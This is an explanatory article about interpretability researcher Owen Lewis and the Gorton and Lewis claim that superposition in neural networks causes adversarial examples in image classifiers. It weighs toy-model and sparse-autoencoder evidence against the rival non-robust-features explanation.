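# Owen Lewis on superposition as the source of adversarial examples

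## Who is Owen Lewis, and what are adversarial examples and superposition?

Owen Lewis works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, at the research company Goodfire. Lewis is known mainly for a claim about what causes adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers have studied these inputs for more than ten years without agreeing on why they exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the cause is superposition, which is when a neural network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlap.

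The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. Gorton and Lewis write that superposition "may be a major contributing factor, or even the primary cause" of adversarial examples, but they conclude from their experiments only that it is at least one cause, possibly among several. They could control the amount of superposition only in small artificial models, so they don't estimate how much it contributes in a real image classifier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already suggested the idea three years earlier, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and tested it briefly.

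### Career

In March 2024 Lewis, then at Google, co-wrote *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how language models recite their training data. It studied GPT-Neo 125M, an open model and the smallest of its family, and compared paragraphs that the model could continue word for word to paragraphs that it could not. For the memorized paragraphs, the gradients (which measure how much a small change to each weight would change the model's error) were larger in the lower layers, and one attention head in a low layer attended mostly to rare, distinctive tokens. Lewis's later work on memorization uses a different method.

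By April 2025 Lewis was at Goodfire. The company's publication list, *Research*, includes a study of a reasoning model from that month, and Lewis is listed as one of its authors in the references of Goodfire's *Painting with concepts*. The paper with Gorton followed in August. That month Lewis was also a core contributor to a report on tracing circuits in language models by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. In November Lewis co-wrote a study of memorization, which Goodfire summarized in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

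Goodfire describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability to understand, learn from and design AI systems. It wants people to be able to debug and shape AI the way they do software. No biography of Lewis or public statement by Lewis on AI risk or governance has turned up. The papers are all joint work, so the views in them belong to all of their authors.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

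In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of a heron "heron" with high confidence. The photograph is 224 pixels on each side, and each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the picture is a list of about 150,000 numbers. An attacker changes every number by at most 2, some up and some down. The two photographs look identical to a person, but the classifier labels the second one "snowplough".

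Random changes of that size would almost never do this. The attacker has to choose the changes, and can calculate them easily with access to the network's weights. For each of the 150,000 numbers, the attacker works out whether raising it would increase or decrease the network's error, then moves it in the direction that increases the error. The simplest attacks do this once, while stronger ones take many small steps and recalculate after each.

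An attacker with no limits could paste in a picture of a snowplough, so researchers set a budget for how much the input can change. A common budget limits the length of the change (its L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when an attacker may change inputs in any way within the budget.

Gorton and Lewis collect several odd facts from earlier work that any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for. Essentially all neural networks have adversarial examples. The changes look like noise, so the altered picture of the heron has no faint snowplough visible in it. An adversarial example made for one network also often fools another that someone else trained separately, which is hard to explain if each network just has its own random flaws.

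The standard defence is adversarial training. During training, the developer attacks the model, gives it the attacked inputs together with the correct labels, and adjusts the weights so that it gets them right. The model has now changed, so the old attacks are out of date and the developer computes new ones, over and over. In symbols, ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average of the loss L(x, y; θ) small, where x is an input and y its correct label. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the worst case small:

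minimize over θ: the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here ε is the budget. The method works, but it takes a lot of computing power and usually makes the model less accurate on unattacked inputs. Gorton and Lewis also use it as an experimental tool, to produce robust models that they can look inside to see what has changed.

### Features as directions

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which one can think of as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Much interpretability research assumes that these points have a simple structure. Gorton and Lewis write it as

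h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b

where h is the layer's activations, each fᵢ is a fixed direction standing for one feature, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in this particular input, and b is a constant offset. If f₁ stands for "dog snout" and f₂ for "red", then a picture of a dog in a red collar gives activations with a good amount of f₁ and a little of f₂. To read a feature back out, a later layer takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which measures how far h extends that way.

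The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen", which suggests that there is a gender direction. Elhage and colleagues also point to image models in which single neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. But many other neurons respond to several unrelated things at once, and neurons in large language models seem to rarely match one clean feature.

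The definition of a feature is less settled than the equation makes it look. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as whatever humans can interpret, but rejected this because a network might find something real that nobody yet understands. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, a definition they admit is slightly circular. This vagueness makes superposition hard to measure, because measuring it means counting features, and nobody has the true list outside artificial models.

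The idea of one feature per direction may also be too simple. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes networks that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Lewis co-authored a related paper with Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026). Gorton and Lewis had noted in a footnote that features could have more than one dimension, but their argument treats each feature as a single direction.

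### Why more features than dimensions can fit

A space with n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another, so a layer with 512 neurons could hold at most 512 features if their directions had to be perpendicular. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. But nearly perpendicular directions still overlap a little, so when one feature is active, a dot product with another feature's direction gives a false reading, called interference, instead of exactly zero.

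Interference does more harm when features occur together more often. Most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Few photographs contain a dog snout, and fewer still contain both a dog snout and a snowplough. If each feature appears in one input out of a hundred, independently of the rest, two given features appear together in only one out of ten thousand. A network that packs such features together can therefore represent many more of them, and the interference seldom does much harm. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, has a matching result. In general, you can't recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter summary of it, but you often can if most of the numbers are zero.

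The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction has length 1, so the dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −½.

| Features active, each at strength 1 | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

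When only feature 1 is active, the other two readings are −½ instead of 0. A ReLU, a function that networks commonly apply, corrects this by turning every negative number into zero and leaving positive numbers alone, so the readings become 1, 0 and 0. When two features are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0, just as when no feature is active. So three features fit into two dimensions, provided that they mostly show up one at a time.

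When five features share the same plane, 72 degrees apart in a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of about 0.31. Activating one feature therefore makes its neighbours read as faintly present, and a ReLU lets these positive readings through. The network can deal with this by adding a negative constant, called a bias, to each reading before the ReLU. A bias of −0.31 cancels the false reading from one neighbour, but if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, the false reading is 0.62 and half of it remains. The bias is set for the amount of interference that normally occurs, and an attacker can create more.

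Elhage and colleagues found that networks do learn such arrangements. They trained tiny models to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the model represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from 80% of inputs), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

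### Sparse autoencoders

In those tiny models the researchers know the features because they made them up. In a real network they have to find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which is a separate network trained on the first one's activations. The SAE has a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and it learns to reconstruct each activation accurately as a sum of just a few of them. Either a penalty or a hard cap keeps down the number of dictionary features active at once, which is called the L0.

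If the superposition picture is right, the dictionary should contain something close to the network's own features. Lindsey and colleagues describe SAEs as an imperfect way to find many of the concepts a model represents, without researchers having to specify them in advance. That imperfection matters because Gorton and Lewis rely on SAEs for all their evidence about superposition in a real image classifier.

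### Where the link to adversarial examples came from

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, cared mainly about superposition as an obstacle to interpretability. Their long paper has one short section on adversarial examples. Its argument uses a tiny model that takes in a list of feature strengths, compresses it and reconstructs it. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so it responds only to the first feature. With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is now some small number. Each ε lets an attacker change the reconstruction of the first feature by changing a different feature in the input.

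The triangle shows how much this helps an attacker. Its weights for feature 1 are (1, −½, −½). Suppose the attacker can change the input by a total length of 0.1. With no overlap, the best plan is to put the whole change into feature 1, which moves the reading by 0.1. In the triangle, the attacker can instead push feature 1 up and the other two down, in proportion to the weights. This moves the reading by 0.1 × √(1 + ¼ + ¼), or about 0.12 (ignoring the bias and the ReLU). The effect grows as more features share the space. In the pentagon, a change of the same length moves the reading by about 0.16.

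More training data of the same kind would not remove the weakness, and a model can be vulnerable without having learned anything wrong. Elhage and colleagues note that even with unlimited data, a model of this type still does best on sparse features by using superposition.

They tested the idea by attacking models trained at different levels of sparsity, limiting the change to each input to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition set in, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without it, closely following the number of features per dimension. The correlation was strong, but the researchers had built everything in the experiment, including the features. They said they were hesitant to speculate about real networks, and that there were compelling theories of adversarial examples that did not require superposition.

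Still, they sketched what a "superposition maximalist" could say. Robust models should perform worse, since they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. They should also be easier to interpret. Adversarial examples might transfer between models, if how features occur together in the data largely determines which ones overlap. Other researchers had already reported evidence for each of these predictions, which makes the idea attractive but means that none of them was risky.

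Elhage and colleagues also tried the reverse, using adversarial training to remove superposition. It reduced superposition, but to eliminate it they had to allow attacks 80% as large as the input, which is not a small change. They suspected that stronger attacks might work better, but didn't pursue this because adversarial training took a lot of compute and they wanted to try other approaches to superposition first.

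## How do Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition causes adversarial examples?

Gorton and Lewis build on a weakness that Elhage and colleagues had pointed out, which is that an attacker can change one feature by changing others that overlap it. They explain how such an attack could spread through a deep network, test the idea on toy models (tiny artificial networks like those of 2022), and look for signs of it in a real image classifier. The toy models give better evidence because Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition in them and measure the effect on robustness. In the real classifier, they could only vary robustness and look for an effect on superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

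### How small pushes add up

Suppose that the attacker of the heron photograph wants to activate a feature for snowplough blades. The picture contains no blade, but the blade feature's direction overlaps with the directions of many other features, and each of those adds a little to the blade reading whenever it is active. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the total false reading is

a₁(f₁ · f_blade) + a₂(f₂ · f_blade) + a₃(f₃ · f_blade) + …

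In an ordinary photograph, few of these features are active, so the total stays small and the negative bias suppresses it. The attacker changes the pixels so that many overlapping features become slightly stronger or weaker, each in whichever direction raises the blade reading. None of these changes would matter alone, but their effects add up.

Suppose 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, and the attacker can make a change with a total length of 0.1. Spread evenly, this changes each feature by 0.01. Each of these changes moves the target's reading by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so all 100 together move it by 0.1, as much as if the attacker had applied the whole change to the target itself. In a random change of the same length, about half the feature changes raise the reading and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels and the reading typically moves by only 0.01. A bias of −0.05 would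 remove that effect completely, but only half of the attack's.

Gorton and Lewis write that an attacker can make the total "arbitrarily large", subject to the budget. The budget matters a lot here. If N features are spread evenly over d dimensions, a change of length ε can move a reading by at most

ε × √(N/d)

This formula gives the 0.12 for the triangle and the 0.16 for the pentagon. The example with 100 overlapping features corresponds to two features per dimension, so even an attacker who also pushes on the target directly reaches only 0.14. Within one layer, then, superposition makes the attacker somewhat stronger, but it's hard to see how a factor of 1.4 could make a model classify a heron as a snowplough.

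The argument depends heavily on its last step, that the damage compounds. The false activations in one layer are inputs to the next, where they can disturb another set of overlapping features, and so on through the network. If each of 18 layers multiplied the attack by 1.4 without losses, the total amplification would be about 430 times. A real network would amplify it far less, since biases and ReLUs remove some of the interference and one change to the pixels can't be ideal for every layer at once. But the example shows how a small weakness in each layer could become a large one overall. Gorton and Lewis describe the compounding in words and don't calculate its size.

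The same mechanism would explain why the changes look like noise, since the features that the attacker pushes on need not have anything to do with snowploughs. They only have to share space with one that does. Gorton and Lewis explain the transfer of attacks between networks with a finding of Elhage and colleagues, that toy models tend to give opposite directions to features that never occur together. Two networks trained on similar data may therefore overlap the same features. Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the odd result that networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images can do well on clean ones, which is that such images contain combinations of useful features. All of these explanations came after the facts they explain, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

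### Turning superposition up and down

The toy models take in the strengths of 100 features, squeeze them into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct the original 100:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, W is the weight matrix that compresses it, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds the biases. Training minimizes the average squared difference between x and x′. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models. To control superposition, they varied the feature density, which is the chance that any given feature is present, from 1.0 (every feature in every input) down to 0.1.

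To measure superposition, Gorton and Lewis added up the squares of all the weights in W, written ‖W‖_F². A learned feature adds about 1 to this sum and an ignored feature adds about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of features learned. Dividing it by the number of dimensions gives features per dimension, and anything above 1 means superposition. The paper prints the formula as ‖W‖_F²/n, but it has just used n for the 100 features, and dividing by 100 would give at most about 1 even for a model that had learned everything. The denominator should be the 20 hidden units, as in the original formula of Elhage and colleagues, so that the measure can go up to about 5. This looks like an error in the notation, not the experiment.

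In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out another weakness of the measure, which is that it changes if all the weights are scaled up or down. A model with slightly smaller weights would seem to have less superposition even if it had learned the same features. But the model can't shrink its weights very far without spoiling its reconstructions.

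The attacks could change each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Gorton and Lewis mainly used a gradient attack, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the reconstruction error. This can fail on sparse inputs, because a ReLU that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, which gives the attack no direction to step in, so they added a little random noise first. Elhage and colleagues had avoided the problem by calculating the best attack on each output feature directly and keeping the most harmful one, but the best attack on one feature doesn't necessarily do the most damage overall.

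Superposition increased as the features became sparser, and vulnerability generally increased with superposition. But vulnerability dropped at moderate sparsity, when the models settled into antipodal superposition. In this arrangement, features come in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, so each pair shares one dimension. The paper doesn't explain the drop. One plausible reason is that a feature in such a pair interferes only with its opposite, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

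In an appendix, Gorton and Lewis repeat the experiment with the attack from 2022 and find a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. This figure applies only to that attack, so it is not the paper's main result. With the gradient attack, the dip breaks the pattern.

Models at the two ends of the density range differ in their input data as well as in their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the difference in data should work against their result, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are active and an attack has fewer paths through the network. They also point to a second experiment, in which they changed superposition without changing the density.

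### Making the toy models robust

In that experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained new models at the same densities on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, for 150,000 steps. At a given density, the adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. They also compared one ordinary model with one robust model. Different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary one. Clean inputs activated only a few features in either model. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features at once in the ordinary model, as the theory predicts, but not in the robust one.

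Gorton and Lewis argue that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while adversarial training keeps it low in the worst case. A model's features can overlap a lot and still interfere little on average, as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together. An attacker makes them occur together, so adversarial training has to reduce the overlap itself.

Elhage and colleagues had already found in a brief experiment that adversarial training reduced superposition in a toy model, so Gorton and Lewis slightly overstate their novelty when they say they believe they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition. The effect depends on sparsity. In a follow-up with toy models, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training consistently made models drop more features only when roughly 78% to 90% of features were absent. At 98% and above, models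 kept all their features with or without adversarial training. If real features are mostly rarer than that, this route to robustness may matter less in real networks.

The robust models were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that vulnerability depends on which features overlap and how, as well as on the number of features. The antipodal dip suggests the same. So even in these models, where superposition clearly affects vulnerability, the number of features per dimension only partly explains it.

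### Looking for superposition in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, that Salman and colleagues had released in 2020. These had been trained on ImageNet photographs against attacks of different sizes, with L2 budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1, 3 and 5. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of each network's four main stages and compared how well the SAEs could reconstruct those outputs.

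For this comparison they used SAEs that keep only the k strongest features on each input, with k set to 8, 16 or 32. Fixing k matters because an SAE that can use more features nearly always reconstructs better. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the robust networks have less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE's dictionary to cover, and probably has more than k of them active at once. The overlap between features also makes it harder to identify which one is responsible for a given activation.

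It is unclear which network they tested. The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but ResNet18's are 64, 128, 256 and 512. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also give 512 for ResNet18's final representation. The printed numbers fit ResNet50, a larger network from the same family. Either the description contains an error or the experiment used a different network. The comparison between robust and ordinary versions could hold in both cases, but anyone repeating it would need to know which network was used. Each SAE had eight times as many features as its stage had dimensions, so the SAE for the last stage had either 4,096 or 16,384 features.

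Gorton and Lewis also used SAEs to study the attacks. If attacks work by pushing on many overlapping features, an attacked picture should activate more dictionary features (have a higher L0) than a clean one. They tested FGSM, which takes a single step, and PGD, which takes many. Just after the first layer, attacked pictures activated about 1.1 times as many dictionary features as clean ones. The ratio was 2 after the first block of layers, 1.5 after the second and between 2 and 4 after the third, depending on the attack. Gorton and Lewis describe this as an increase throughout the model, although the ratio was lower after the second block than after the first.

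Apart from that dip, the increase is what compounding would produce, but it could have a more ordinary cause. An SAE learns from activations on normal pictures, so any strange input might make it use more features. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size would help rule this out.

### What else could lower the SAE loss?

The argument is weakest where it infers less superposition from better reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis admit that SAE loss is only a proxy for superposition. They say their conclusion fails only if adversarial training lowers the loss by changing something else, and they have no hypotheses for what that could be. In a footnote, they add that their theory deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later thinks of another explanation.

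That is partly fair, but the credit it deserves depends on how surprising the result was. Other researchers already knew that robust networks tend to be easier to interpret. If adversarial training simplifies a network's activations in almost any way, they will probably be easier for an SAE to reconstruct.

One possible explanation comes from *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), which reported that adversarial training led to sparser weight matrices of lower rank, whose outputs vary along fewer independent directions. If the activations of robust ResNets also vary along fewer directions, a handful of dictionary features would capture more of the variation, which would lower the SAE loss without changing how much the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations using each model's own mean and standard deviation, which removes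 differences in scale but not in how many directions the activations vary along. The link between rank and robustness isn't simple, though. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) calls it context-dependent and associates higher rank with robustness to random noise.

Another candidate comes from a Goodfire study by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, which thanks Lewis for feedback. Goodfire's research page listed it nine days after the paper on adversarial examples. A feature manifold is a feature with more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays. An SAE's dictionary contains only single directions, so it needs several to reproduce a circle. When the researchers trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling as the SAE used more dictionary features, up to several dozen, each covering a shorter arc. With some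 higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 dictionary features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two dictionary features per dimension.

SAE loss therefore depends on the shape of the features as well as their number. In Michaud and colleagues' mathematical model, the loss varies with shape even though different features occupy perpendicular spaces, so there is no superposition. If adversarial training flattened or simplified a network's curved features, its SAE loss could fall while their overlap stayed the same.

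Whether this happens in ResNet18 is an open question. Michaud and colleagues did not study adversarial training or settle whether curved features cause trouble for SAEs in practice. They think features usually vary in strength, and in that case the loss levels off early. They also checked Inception-v1, an older image classifier, and found that a meaningful fraction of the SAE's features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature. This could be because the SAE covers curved features piece by piece, or because it learned some features twice.

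A later paper that Lewis co-wrote, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B spread curved concepts such as years and colours over many partly redundant features. The paper concludes that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered such a concept as one coherent object. Language models may differ from image classifiers in this respect, but the finding makes it harder to infer the number of features in a network from the SAE's loss.

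Different measures can even give opposite results. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how SAE activity is distributed across the dictionary, and found that adversarial training can increase this number, including in the deep layers of ResNet-18.

### The limits they state and the trade-off they draw

Even with a perfect measure of superposition, the ResNet18 experiment could show only that adversarial training lowers superposition, not that superposition had made the network vulnerable. Similarly, if an exercise programme lowers both people's weight and their blood pressure, that doesn't prove that their weight was raising their blood pressure. A direct test would change superposition in a real network while leaving everything else alone, and Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this. They rely on the toy models for evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

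Gorton and Lewis write that the evidence "strongly suggests" that superposition is a major factor, although they can't estimate its share. It's hard to see how they can know this without such an estimate. The toy experiments make a good case that superposition can cause vulnerability, but the paper has very little evidence about how much of ResNet18's vulnerability comes from it.

Gorton and Lewis think that if superposition turns out to be a primary cause of adversarial examples, there is a fundamental and unavoidable trade-off between robustness and capacity. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so making it robust would mean giving up some of that extra capacity. If superposition is a primary cause, work on robustness and interpretability would also have much the same goal.

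The trade-off is less strict than "unavoidable" suggests, because it applies to a network of a fixed size. A toy model with 100 hidden units instead of 20 could give every feature its own dimension and lose nothing, so a developer might be able to gain robustness by enlarging the network instead of accepting lower accuracy. The paper also found that antipodal models were less vulnerable than some models with less superposition, so arranging a network's features better might add some robustness without enlarging the network or giving up any features.

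## Does superposition explain adversarial examples better than non-robust features do?

Superposition doesn't yet explain adversarial examples in real image classifiers better than non-robust features do. The main rival explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), whose title Gorton and Lewis adapted for their own paper. It holds that the data contains non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Networks learn these patterns because they are useful, and attackers reverse them. The main experiment behind this explanation used ordinary image classifiers, and nobody has tested whether superposition can explain its result. Superposition does better in toy models, where it predicts in detail which changes an attacker will make.

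### What a non-robust feature is

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" differently from interpretability researchers. For them, a feature is any function f that takes an input and gives a number, such as how furry a picture looks. It need not be a direction in any network's activations. They consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and they scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

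E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label of a normal picture, but not after an attacker makes a small change to the picture. Suppose that herons have the label +1 and snowploughs −1, and that two features each have a usefulness of 0.6. One measures the shape of the neck and moves by at most 0.2 for each unit of change to the picture. The other measures a faint texture and moves by up to 2. An attacker who can change the picture by up to 0.5 units can lower the first feature's usefulness by 0.1, to 0.5, but can lower the second's by 1, to −0.4, so it points to the wrong class. *Two Examples of Useful,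 Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that this subtraction is exact for linear features. Ordinary training doesn't reward using the neck over the texture, because both predict the label equally well on normal pictures.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They took a picture of, say, a cat, attacked it until a standard classifier labelled it "bird", and then gave it the label "bird". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested that classifier on clean pictures with correct labels. If the attacks had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real birds.

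They chose the wrong labels in two ways, either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every picture of a class the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy on clean test pictures. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
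|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores, but they are the hardest to explain away. With random labels, an attack might leave a faint trace of ordinary bird features in the picture, and a network could learn from that trace because nothing else there predicts the label. Under the fixed rule, visible cats always come with the label "bird", so a network that relied on visible features would call clean cats birds. The new classifier still got 43.7% of the clean pictures right. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the random-label design on five biomedical datasets and found useful non-robust features there too.

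Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of dataset by altering pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, so the same kind of network, trained in the same way, can be fragile or robust depending on its data. This doesn't rule out superposition, since a network has fewer features to pack if its data contains fewer.

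Gorton and Lewis answer the mislabelled-data result in one cell of a table. They propose that the attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but don't test this. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with their explanation for why attacks look like noise, which is that the attacker pushes on features unrelated to the target. A network that learned to associate those unrelated features with "bird" shouldn't get much better at recognizing clean birds. Their answer could still work if the attacks also push on real bird features, but then those features have to outweigh the cat that is clearly visible in the image.

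Goh had raised a related possibility in 2019. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that meets the definition of non-robust, even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts anything. Interference produces much the same mixture. For example, the reading for snowplough blades combines the signal from real blades with small contributions from unrelated features.

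In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the fixed-rule experiment rules them out as an explanation of its result. With a mixture, they argued, an attack would reverse only the useless part, while the useful part would still point to the original class. The new network would then learn to connect cat features with "bird" and fail on clean pictures. This argument is a serious problem for superposition as a complete explanation, and Gorton and Lewis don't address it.

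### Transfer, noise and the cost of robust training

Both views can explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues think networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. Gorton and Lewis instead attribute transfer to similar overlaps between features in different networks.

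The noisy look of the changes doesn't separate the two views either. Patterns that predict the label don't have to mean anything to people, so they could look like noise too. Gorton and Lewis's counts of active dictionary features are weaker evidence for superposition than they first appeared. In September 2025 Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting bug that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked pictures. In the corrected figures, pictures attacked with PGD activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean pictures up to the third stage and 2.8 times as many in the last. The single-step attack, FGSM, had almost no effect by the last stage (1.02 times). An attacker who pushed on many non-robust features at once could also produce the increase seen with PGD.

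The views differ more on why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues argue that robust models stop using patterns that really do predict the label, while Gorton and Lewis argue that they have room for fewer features. A wider network should recover the lost accuracy if Gorton and Lewis are right, but not if Ilyas and colleagues are, because an attacker can reverse the patterns that robust models give up at any network width. The loss isn't inevitable even on Ilyas and colleagues' view. They describe an artificial dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and only adversarial training finds it.

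### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. The method attacks one ResNet18 while trying to keep ten others, trained on the same data, giving the right answer. This steers the attack away from anything the networks share.

The resulting attacks fooled their target about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained network. With an L2 budget, 1.7% transferred, compared to 82.5% for ordinary PGD attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these attacks, the new classifier learned the wrong labels, as one would naively expect, and nothing about the real classes. It scored only 2.8% on clean pictures, against 33.2% with PGD.

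Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large attacks, but when a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed nearly all its answers.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and the original paper does include this caveat in a footnote. They were arguing that fixing bugs would not be enough. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, because the attacks that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats adversarial examples that come from useful features and those that don't as separate phenomena,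 and calls the latter "adversarial bugs".

Superposition could in principle produce both attacks that transfer between networks, through feature overlaps that many networks share, and attacks that don't, through overlaps peculiar to one network. Because it can account for either kind, Nakkiran's result is at most weak evidence for superposition.

### Casper, Davies and the width of networks

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence in February 2023 and concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features. Casper gave the most weight to the mislabelled-data experiment, and pointed out that Nakkiran's bugs appear only when an attacker looks for them. Casper also doubted that the toy models of Elhage and colleagues had shown much about superposition. A model that learns more features gives an attacker more features to manipulate, so it might be more vulnerable even if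 the features don't overlap.

Casper's main objection was about the shape of networks. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and performance. Casper cited *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which had found the opposite.

Xander Davies disagreed, in a comment listed in *All of Xander Davies's Comments + Replies*. Davies saw no reason why narrower, deeper networks should have more superposition, since two networks that learn the same features and have the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of it. Davies also thought superposition could plausibly explain why adversarial examples are both very common and bugs, and was surprised that Casper had counted the evidence on superposition as support for the view that they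 are features. Casper replied that the comparison between networks depends on whether superposition describes a whole network or a single layer. If a layer has to carry a certain amount of information about an input, a thin layer must carry more of it per neuron.

The study's results can't settle this question. The study found that deep, narrow networks were more robust for a given amount of computation, but that neither depth nor width correlated substantially with robustness overall. Testing superposition would also require counting the features in each layer, because a narrow layer that represents fewer features may have no more superposition than a wide one.

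### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

The most detailed evidence for superposition since Gorton and Lewis's paper comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which they revised and retitled for ICML 2026. Their toy models classify inputs made of k groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. If m is smaller than k, the classes have to overlap.

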